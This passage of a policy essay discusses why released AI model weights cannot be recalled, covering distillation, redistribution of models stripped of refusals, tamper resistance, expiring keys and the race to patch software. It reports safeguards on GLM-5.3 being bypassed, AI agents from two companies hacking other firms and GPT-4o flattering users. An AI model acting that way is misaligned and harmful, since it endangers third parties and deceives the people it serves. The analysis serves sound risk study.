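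### Outputs and the models trained on them

Customers keep the answers they have already received. During Fable's first days, some users saved records of its programming sessions, including the commands it issued and the files it changed. Glint-Research's *Fable 5 traces* (2026) collects 4,665 such examples from 60 sessions. Glint-Research checked the collection on 19 June, a week into the suspension. It was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, which showed about 38,200 downloads by late June, according to owj0421's list *fable5*. Far fewer people may have the collection, because one person or program can download it many times.

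Developers can train a new model on another model's saved answers, a method called distillation. They send the original model many questions, then adjust the new model's weights until it answers them similarly, without needing the original's weights. Researchers showed in 2016 that they could copy simple models very accurately this way. With large models the result is an approximation or a partial reconstruction, according to the review of earlier work in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026).

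Some companies collect a model's outputs on a large scale to train their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described campaigns that had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. More than 13 million of them went to the Chinese company MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. At that speed, a company could have collected many exchanges with Fable in the three days before its suspension. Anthropic's September report on misuse mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, but it may not date from those three days, since most of Fable's time on the market came after the suspension.

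By 15 June, three days after Anthropic switched Fable off, an amateur had put a small-scale imitation of it online. For *Qwable v1*, lordx64 (2026) took an open-weight Chinese model that already imitated an earlier Claude model and trained it further on 4,659 of the saved Fable examples. The training took 14 hours on one rented processor and cost about $70. A compressed version runs on a good home graphics card.

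Qwable is a poor substitute for Fable. Its training examples came mostly from one developer's week of work. lordx64, who published the model without any test results, warned that its reasoning came from the earlier Claude model. Qwable learned the format Fable uses to give commands to other programs but made up the command names. A company with millions of saved Fable answers would probably get much closer to the original.

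Qwable's weights are public, though, and Anthropic's servers play no part in running it, so Anthropic can't switch it off as it did Fable.

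## Withdrawing an AI model whose weights are public

In April 2024 Microsoft took down two language models a few hours after publishing their weights, but by then it could no longer recall them. The models belonged to a family called WizardLM-2, developed by the company's WizardLM research team. The team had put the weights on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence and promised those of a third version within days. After the takedown, it told users that it had "accidentally missed" required toxicity testing, which measures how often a model produces insults, threats and similar material, and that it would re-release the models once it had finished the test.

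By then several people had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The licence allowed this. OctoAI, which ran public models on its own servers for customers, had just begun offering the larger version and kept it available. The company said the removal increased interest because Reddit users wanted a model they presumed was toxic. Microsoft could still hold back the third version, which the team had not yet uploaded.

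OctoAI then asked a testing company, Vijil, to run the kind of check Microsoft had missed. The larger model scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the model Microsoft had built it on. On 50 prompts written to provoke it, it passed 96 per cent, while the earlier model passed all of them. OctoAI had a reason to want a good result because it was selling access, but the copies probably did little harm. The people who uploaded them in those first hours could not have known that, because nobody had published a test.

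### How copies of modified models accumulate

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it. Other people then modify some of these models so that they no longer refuse, and publish the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies among the modified models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, or about 2.4 copies for each original. The compressed copies store each weight less precisely, so they take up less memory and run on cheaper machines.

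At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, 61 per cent of them only one, but three accounts produced 52 per cent of the redistributions. The largest of the three takes requests from the public, in about 3,000 discussions so far. The rate of re-uploading in the earlier copying model therefore depends on what users want and hardly at all on what the original author wants.

The second-largest account, which had published 936 redistributions, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs reports that downstream copies of these redistributions are still available but doesn't count the copies, so the report doesn't show how many of the 936 became harder to find.

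The number of repackaged versions per original also varies widely around the average of 2.4. Other accounts had repackaged one producer's 192 originals about 1,800 times, roughly nine times each. The remaining originals averaged just under two versions each. Deleting an obscure original soon after its release may therefore remove the only public copy, much as quick action by PyPI's staff sometimes kept malicious packages off the mirrors.

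These counts are rough. 10a Labs had the AI model GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results in a single pass, and no person checked a sample of its decisions. The figures count repositories, several of which may contain the same weights in different formats. 10a Labs also searched only Hugging Face for models and GitHub for programs that use them, which leaves out the Chinese site ModelScope, private servers and direct downloads, so the true number of copies is probably higher. More importantly, 10a Labs did not follow individual models over time to see which ones survived a removal. It inferred from how many copies exist and who holds them that removing an original barely reduces availability.

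Hosts also have to keep up with new models. Producers published about 89 original models a month until an automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 afterwards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July it had been hosting more than 6,500 models tagged as lacking safeguards, and many were still there in November.

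### The few places most users go

The same figures can support a more hopeful conclusion, because a few accounts and registries supply most users. If Hugging Face deleted everything the three largest redistributors had published, about 3,960 of the 8,164 redistributions would remain. That is still more than one per original, but many users would probably not look for them.

10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend a modified model, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The instructions for 43 per cent of the programs mention Ollama, a free program for running models at home that has its own registry, and those for 14 per cent tell users to download directly from Hugging Face. One family of models supplies 30 per cent of the programs, mainly because Ollama offers it by default and users can install it with one command.

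The timing also suggests that convenience matters more than the number of models available. Developers published about 30 of these programs a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and months before the surge in new original models. But programs that use AI were multiplying generally in those years, so Ollama can't account for all of the growth.

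If Ollama dropped a model, a programmer could switch to another source in a few minutes, but someone who only knows the Ollama command might give up. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly consider removal by hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but expect motivated ones to find copies that others have kept or uploaded elsewhere.

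Acting against redistributors would also affect people with no interest in modified models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that groups which compress and adapt other people's models had become a major part of the system. Among models created in the year to August 2025, one community account received 16.4 per cent of downloads, compared with 9.6 per cent for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The third-largest redistributor in 10a Labs' data has published more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary. A host would do much less damage by removing particular files from such an account than by closing it.

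### Hardware and hosting companies

A person who has a model's weights still needs a machine that can run them. The memory required, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. The table shows the results for weights compressed to four bits. The prices are for server processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which Solaiman and colleagues estimated in 2025 to cost $25,000 apiece.

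| Number of weights | Memory for the weights | Smallest suitable machine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 24 billion | 12 GB | A good home graphics card |
| 405 billion | About 203 GB | Three server processors, about $75,000 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Seven server processors, about $175,000 |

The largest public models are now at the bottom of this table. The Chinese company Z.AI, for example, has released an open model with a trillion weights. But 41 per cent of the entries in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion weights, and most people with a recent laptop could run a model of that size. Longpre and colleagues found that the average model downloaded in 2025 was 17 times the size of the average in 2020. Models averaged only 217 million weights before late 2022, so the typical model downloaded in 2025 probably had a few billion.

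The need for powerful hardware is therefore little protection against a harmful capability that fits in a small model, though it does more to limit the use of the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written with staff of Z.AI, that the danger from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and adapting them takes a lot of computing power and skill.

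A large model can be run more cheaply on a desktop computer, though slowly, or on rented processors. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $10,000, enough for one user to run DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights, at low speed. An attacker who wanted hundreds of copies working at once would still need servers. The maker of Qwable, the imitation of Fable, rented one processor for about $5 an hour in June 2026. At that price, seven would cost about $35 an hour.

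Anyone who rents the model or the machines to run it depends on a company that can refuse them as a customer. A firm such as OctoAI runs a named model and passes on the answers, so it can drop the model as quickly as Anthropic switched off Fable. A firm that rents out bare machines, however, may not know what its customers run on them. Tse and colleagues describe distribution sites and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control, where staff could check customers' identities and watch for misuse.

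Not every host would cooperate. Venice.ai openly sells access to modified models, charging $0.20 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for one of them. It also commissioned a modified model with 24 billion weights, which others redistributed 73 times on Hugging Face. Even if a government made Venice.ai stop selling access, a customer could run that model on a home graphics card.

### Why a corrected model does not replace the faulty one

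A developer that finds a fault in a public model can publish a better version, but it cannot replace the copies people already have. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with closed models, whose hosts can give every user a fix at once. When GPT-4o began flattering people in 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released a few months later. That model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

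The problem resembles the slow spread of the Log4j fix but is harder to solve. A programmer can usually replace an old copy of Log4j with a new one and leave the rest of the program alone. If a company has trained a public model further on its own documents, the developer's corrected weights don't include the changes from that training, so the company would normally have to repeat it on the new version and test the result. Anyone who offers a compressed copy has to compress the new weights and upload them. Many of these people have never been in contact with the developer and may not hear of the fault.

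Honest users eventually move on because better models keep appearing. Longpre and colleagues treat downloads of a model more than a year old as poor evidence of real use, since automated software accounts for so many of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests replacing a harmful model with a safer version to make the old one obsolete sooner. This should help with faults that users dislike, such as a bias or a security hole, but not with a model's ability to assist with an attack, because people who want that ability have a strong reason to keep the old version.

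### The European power to recall a model

The European Commission has had the power to act against general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to limit a model's availability in the European Union, withdraw it or recall it. It can also make a provider's own promises binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives the maximum fine for non-compliance as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small.

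A recall request would come late in the enforcement process. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with the provider its "first tool of choice". The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall over specific incidents.

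Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's AI agents. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the following month the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, although lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. Both companies run their leading models on servers they control or have contracts for, so they could recall those models if the Commission requested it.

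Suppose the Commission asked OpenAI to recall gpt-oss-120b instead. OpenAI could delete the weights from its own pages, ask Hugging Face and Ollama to remove other copies, and write to the companies it knew were using the model. It could not cancel their licences, because it released the model under Apache 2.0. It also could not reach anyone who had downloaded the model without giving a name. OpenAI might still have fulfilled the request, because the Act defines recall by what a measure aims to achieve. That definition covers AI systems, not models, but the Commission would probably interpret "recall" the same way for models.

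Article 93 is also directed at providers, and most redistributors probably aren't providers. Under the rules that Tse and colleagues summarise, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or risk. Compressing a model hardly does that. To get a redistributor's copies removed, the Commission would have to use other laws against the hosting site or ask it to take them down voluntarily.

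A licence that the developer can end, like Llama's, would help only a little, because its terms often don't reach people who use modified versions of the model. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that people who upload these versions do not reliably carry over the original's restrictions on use.

Officials and developers have acknowledged these limits. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 US government report on open weights, concluded that their release "cannot feasibly be reversed". In their framework, Tse and colleagues advise developers to suspend a release when the risk is unacceptable. If developers discover the risk only after publication, they should turn to measures in the wider world, because they can't take the weights back.

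### Leaving knowledge out of the model

Because recall works so poorly, researchers have tried to make models safer once developers lose control of them. Hosted models depend heavily on separate programs that screen requests and answers, like the filter Anthropic added when it restored Fable. A developer can publish such a filter with its weights, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes these filters as trivial to disable. The protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves and survive further training by someone who wants to remove it.

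The best results so far come from filtering the training data. A model learns most of what it knows from this text, so developers can try to remove the dangerous parts, such as detailed material on biological weapons, before training begins. Anyone who later wants the model's help with such weapons has to teach it the subject, not just get it to answer.

The UK AI Security Institute, with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tested models trained on filtered data. These models were more than ten times as good at resisting harmful retraining as models with defences added after training, and the filtering did not significantly reduce general performance. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, according to Casper and colleagues, though it also removed many harmless documents. The models were small, with about 7 billion weights. Larger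 models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filtering, but nobody has established how much stricter.

Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, found their own form of data filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. The different results are hard to explain because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. OpenAI did report that versions of gpt-oss it deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. If the filtering made little difference, they probably stayed below it mainly because of the model's general limits.

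Filtering seems to work best on a whole scientific field. It has had little effect on abusive language or very narrow scientific topics. Hacking is a particularly awkward case because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers, so a model trained without it would also be worse at finding and fixing flaws. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example by connecting it to a search engine. How much this matters depends on the subject, since a document an expert could follow may be useless to a model with no background knowledge.

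Several of the researchers who recommend filtering most strongly also ran the experiment that supports it, so confirmation by other groups on larger models would be valuable. Even if filtering works as well as these researchers hope, developers can apply it only to models they haven't trained yet. It won't change the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

### Training a model to resist changes

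In tamper-resistant training, the developer takes a model that has already learned dangerous material and tries to train it so that later attempts to bring out the harmful behaviour fail or damage the model's other abilities. Ideally, undoing this protection would cost nearly as much as training a new model.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that people can undo current defences within minutes, using only dozens of training examples. Some defences are meant to make a model forget a subject, but Tse and colleagues cite work showing that these mostly hide the knowledge. They also warn that the usual tests can make a defence look more durable than it is, since it may withstand the attack its designers chose but fail against a slightly different one.

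Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model, so they set a more modest goal of making harmful changes expensive. If safeguards raised the cost of a modification from a few dollars to $100,000, far fewer people would attempt it. But one group that paid could publish the modified model, and redistributors would copy it like any other, so everyone else would get it free.

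A newer idea is to train a model so that a dangerous skill sits in a separate part of the weights, which the developer removes before publication. The developer could keep the full version on its own servers for approved users. The published weights would lack the skill, so the developer would not have to block access to it in a file that other people control. Researchers have demonstrated this only on a small scale.

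### Keys that expire

Weights that run only with a key would come closest to a real recall. The developer would publish them in encrypted form, and a processor would decrypt them internally after receiving a key. To withdraw the model, the developer would stop issuing keys. If each key lasted thirty days, authorised copies would stop working within that time without anyone having to find them. Short-lived web certificates similarly limit how long a stolen private key is useful.

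Tse and colleagues consider encrypted weights and keys managed inside the processor promising, but nobody has demonstrated them with a leading model. Each processor would have to hide the decrypted weights from its owner, who may have years to look for a flaw. If one owner extracted them, they could publish a copy that needed no key. Changing the key would then affect only people still using the encrypted version. DVD encryption had the same weakness, which the program DeCSS exploited.

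Expiring keys would also take away the independence that leads many users to choose public weights. A hospital could lose its model because the developer went bankrupt or a government ordered it to stop issuing keys. The arrangement would be closer to hosting on the customer's premises, which might be a sensible compromise for a dangerous model.

### Marks that identify copies

Watermarks can help people recognise a model, but they don't prevent anyone from using it. One kind is a hidden pattern in the weights, designed to remain detectable after someone has compressed or retrained the model. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to work out whether one descends from the other. Another kind of watermark is embedded in the text or pictures a model produces and can help investigators trace their origin, but a person running the model at home can turn it off or train it away.

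The UK AI Security Institute says people can defeat weight watermarks with some effort, and compares the watermarks to fingerprints in a criminal investigation. Watermarks would be useful in surveys like the one in which 10a Labs could not identify the model family behind 6.3 per cent of entries. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could also check every upload for the watermarks of withdrawn models, and so block many re-uploads without waiting for a complaint.

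The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution sites to adopt such checks. Redistributors could avoid them by moving to a site that didn't check, and a copy passed between private computers would never go through a distribution site.

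## Changing the target when the capability cannot be withdrawn

Once people can download a model that is good at hacking, nobody can take it back, and defenders have to fix the software it would attack. This puts them in a race. If attackers obtain a capability *L* months after it first exists, and defenders need *M* months to change what it works against, the exposed period is

*E* = *M* − *L*

when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Both periods start on the day the capability first exists, so the formula assumes that defenders hear of it at once. Each month they start late adds a month to *M*.

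### The race for four targets

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The scores behind the estimate come from an index that combines many hacking tests (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

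Six to seven months probably overstates how long defenders have before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a model whose weights became public in November performed about as well as a closed model from June. Criminals with a stolen access key may be able to use a closed model without waiting for an open-weight equivalent.

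The time it takes to write a fix is a useful starting point for *M*. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), serious flaws found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably leaves out flaws nobody had yet patched, so it is a low estimate.

| Target | Basis for *M* | *M* | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Two weeks for a fix, which the operator installs on its own servers | Half a month | None |
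| Browser | Two weeks for a fix, and an assumed month for automatic updates to reach most users | 1.5 months | None |
| Embedded library, half of its dependants fixed | The 308 days that half of the affected libraries needed to drop vulnerable Log4j | 10 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Embedded library, down to its floor | The fall in vulnerable Log4j downloads from December 2021 to mid-2024 | 30 months | 23 to 24 months |
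| Cryptographic algorithm | The US defence deadline at the end of 2031, counted from December 2026 | 60 months | 53 to 54 months |

The library appears twice because *M* depends on how much of the installed base has to change. A hospital that patches its own systems in a week is safe from that flaw even if other organisations take years, but a government worried about all hospitals has to count the slowest to patch.

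The cryptographic figure is the least certain, because a method for breaking an algorithm may not spread at the same speed as general hacking ability. Twelve years passed between the first serious theoretical attack on SHA-1 and the first real collision, just long enough for browsers to stop accepting SHA-1 certificates. Nobody outside a small group knows how quickly others could find the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. The calculation also leaves out messages that an eavesdropper recorded before the migration.

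### When the fix reveals the flaw

The zero for the browser in the table covers only the flaws that defenders find and fix during their head start. After a capable model becomes public, attackers can use it on every flaw that comes to light later, and they can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Open-source developers often publish a correction to the source code before the update reaches users, so anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong.

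Epoch AI's researchers tested how well GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay, known as the patch gap. In an offline test environment, the model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, without human help and for about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome, though they think better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

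A browser maker can respond by shortening the patch gap, the time between publishing a fix and delivering the update. That is much harder for router firmware, which has the same gap and often no automatic updates.

### Giving the repairer a head start

The oldest way to lengthen *L* is coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer and agrees not to publish it until a deadline. The usual deadline is 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes first. The delay gives the maintainer time to write a patch, and the deadline keeps them from ignoring the report indefinitely.

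Secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the same flaw. If others rediscover a given flaw at a steady rate *r* per month, the chance that somebody has found it after *t* months is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At a rate of 5 per cent a month, the chance is about 14 per cent after 90 days. At 30 per cent a month, it is about 26 per cent after 30 days and 59 per cent after 90. These rates are invented, since nobody has published a reliable one, but they show why a long private period makes less sense as rediscovery becomes more common.

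In November 2026 Anthropic shortened its deadlines for disclosing software flaws. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says it did so because flaws are being rediscovered more often as models improve, but gives no rate. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious ones after 30 days and others after 45. It will also release full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. The deadline for flaws already under attack stays at seven days.

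A shorter deadline doesn't increase the amount of work a maintainer can do. Maintainers have already left some of Anthropic's serious reports unresolved for more than 90 days, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that those flaws have outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic will negotiate separate timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. These cases also have the largest *M*, so secrecy will have to last longest for the people who most need it.

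### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used Project Glasswing to try to give software maintainers a head start against a whole capability. On 7 April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks by itself. It gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software instead of releasing the model generally. It added about 150 more organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

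In the first month, the partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, including about 400 at Cloudflare. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Anthropic itself also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where fixes came much more slowly. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

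By November the gap between discovery and repair had widened, though estimates of its size differ. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of those figures with Anthropic's own, found that the 217 left out many flaws that maintainers had fixed without replying to the report. Including them brings the total to 629. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings to maintainers, so a fairer estimate of the repair rate is 629 out of 5,087, or about 12 per cent.

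Even 12 per cent may understate how willing maintainers are to make fixes. Anthropic added 4,613 entries to its public list between 8 September and 2 November, which left many maintainers less than two months to respond. The numbers also exclude any repairs that companies such as Microsoft made to their own products, since outsiders can't count those.

Some reports also did not warrant a fix. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. By VulnCheck's count, curl had rejected 19 of the 34 public reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and not yet assessed the other nine. Outside reviewers had judged 94 per cent of a different sample valid, but that sample covered only about a sixth of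 all findings.

It is also unclear how many of the flaws were found because the model was better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, but its authors were unsure about the practical gain in finding flaws. According to a summary of their reasoning in the research digest jc-aiwiki, spending on the search surged at the same time, which may explain some of the extra discoveries. If older models could have found the same flaws with a bigger budget, attackers could have found them too, and the defenders' head start was smaller than it looked, though the repairs would still have been worth making.

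The project kept the model from the general public for about two months, until Anthropic released a safeguarded version as Fable 5. Before that release, by mid-May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing attacks, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that keeping such abilities from attackers was no longer possible. The argument was right about the trend but somewhat early, since in October the best open-weight model still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index.

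GLM-5.3 was close enough to worry Anthropic, though. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai had announced it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, to test and strengthen the model's controls. In the table, a two-week delay shortens the exposure of a library or an algorithm by half a month.

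### Why the wait ends without a leak

A company can guard its weights perfectly and still lose its lead, because others develop the same capability themselves and the price of using it falls. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately. Withholding the method keeps it from people who would have copied it, but doesn't stop a third group from discovering it independently.

Distillation may also help competitors catch up. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, on the outputs of American models. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

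Falling cost brings a capability within reach of more attackers each month. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If an attack costs *C* today, an attacker can spend *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year, the attacker has to wait

12 × ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*k*) months

With *k* at 13, an attack that costs $100,000 today would cost $1,000 in about 21 or 22 months. The $1,000 Firefox attack would cost about $77 in a year.

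The result depends heavily on *k*, and estimates of *k* vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold a year on another. At those rates, the wait for the $100,000 attack would be about 17 months or nearly four years, respectively. No one has measured the rate for hacking.

Capable models also soon run on cheaper hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, a result it repeats in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. But open-weight models' lag in general ability has not steadily shrunk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated a lag of 93 days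 for the best open-weight model in December. Even with a steady lag, new capabilities reach the public every few months.

### What AI can speed up, and what it can't

AI can shorten *M* when an organisation controls the code it is repairing. Companies used an Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. Volunteer maintainers have to decide whether to believe a stranger's report and then find time to act on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the 629 repairs in other people's projects took seven months, which also suggests that such repairs are slower.

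AI can also do much of the tedious work of code migration, which means changing every part of a large program that relies on an old library or format. In 2025 Google engineers described 39 such migrations in the company's own code. A language model wrote roughly three-quarters of the code changes, and the developers estimated that it halved the time they spent. A hospital's supplier could benefit in the same way, but the hospital would still have to accept and install the new version.

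The benefit depends on how much of *M* is spent writing code. Suppose a library's fix takes ten months to reach half of its dependants, including two weeks to write it. If AI wrote the fix instantly, *M* would fall by only 5 per cent. For the browser in the table, writing the fix instantly would cut *M* by a third.

Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program can't fail in some specified way, has the same limit. It could remove a whole class of flaws from a library, but only products whose makers adopt the verified version would be safer.

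Checking possible flaws is already a bottleneck. As of October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws it had in open-source software. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, which moved the checking to people who were already busy. On 26 October, curl began requiring people to report minor and medium flaws in public because so many reports were arriving. That saves its maintainers time but gives up the private period for those flaws.

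Once a patch exists, it still has to be installed, which jyn's *a year to fix security* calls "the hard remaining part". Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October 2026 that flaws attackers already exploit typically take three months to patch. Some of that time is neglect, but some is testing, and the CrowdStrike outage showed what can happen when a company skips it. AI could help with testing too, but it can't give an old electricity meter more memory, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before changing a scanner's software.

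Operators who can't install a patch in time can still make an attack harder. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, tightening default settings and keeping thorough logs. These measures help against many flaws at once, including ones nobody has found yet, so operators rely less on installing each patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

### Using the interval deliberately

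Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, proposed in 2025 that governments treat the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", a warning period in which society should prepare. Toner argued that stopping the spread permanently would become harder each year as costs fell, and would require increasingly intrusive control over who may use computers and for what.

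Preparation can include more than patches. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. Against ransomware attacks on a hospital, police could pursue the gangs, technicians could fix the software flaws, and the hospital could keep offline backups and practise working on paper. It can make the backups without knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

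Others would put more effort into lengthening *L*. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for keeping the weights of the most capable models, and the chips needed to run them, away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The two approaches can work together, since better security at AI companies gives everyone else longer to prepare. But they conflict over public weights, because eventual release is acceptable to a government that relies on buffers but not to one committed to containment.

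The main weakness of a buffer is that it helps only if people use it. Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a trial so far, and its participants found flaws much faster than open-source maintainers repaired them. It also gave early access mostly to organisations that were already good at updating their software. A small water company running equipment from a defunct manufacturer has a far larger *M* than those organisations and was unlikely to get early access.

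There may also be no buffer, because *L* is zero if an open-weight developer reaches a capability first or a closed one fails to notice what its model can do. Six months is little help to somebody who needs five years to adapt, unless they started before the capability appeared, as happened with the move to post-quantum cryptography.

### Targets nobody can patch

Some harms can't be prevented by fixing software. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it received, and none of the biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons. Engineers can fix a flaw in a router, but people can't change their bodies on request to resist a new disease.

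The nearest equivalent to a patch is a vaccine. Britain authorised its first COVID vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most of the population took many more months. Vaccine developers generally can't start until they know which agent they face, so an early warning about a model's abilities helps them less than it helps a browser maker. Governments can still use the time, for example by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, or by improving ventilation and disease monitoring.

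Even less can be changed about the target of a faked image. The victim of a program like DeepNude can't replace her face, and labels certifying genuine photographs don't help when people know the picture is fake and share it anyway. Websites can remove the images and courts can punish the people who make them, but usually only after the victim has been harmed.

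## Deciding whether to publish what cannot be withdrawn

A developer has the most control over a dangerous program or AI model just before publishing it. Developers and governments therefore have to decide beforehand whether it should be published, usually without knowing how much harm that would do.

### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of decision in 1974. Their example was wild land that an owner could build on now or leave alone for the time being. An owner who waits can still build next year, perhaps knowing more about what the land is worth in its natural state, but can't get the wilderness back after building. Arrow and Fisher concluded that when people will learn more later, an act they can't undo must meet a stricter test than a simple comparison of expected benefits and costs. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking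 risks. Economists use the term "option value" for the advantage of keeping the choice open.

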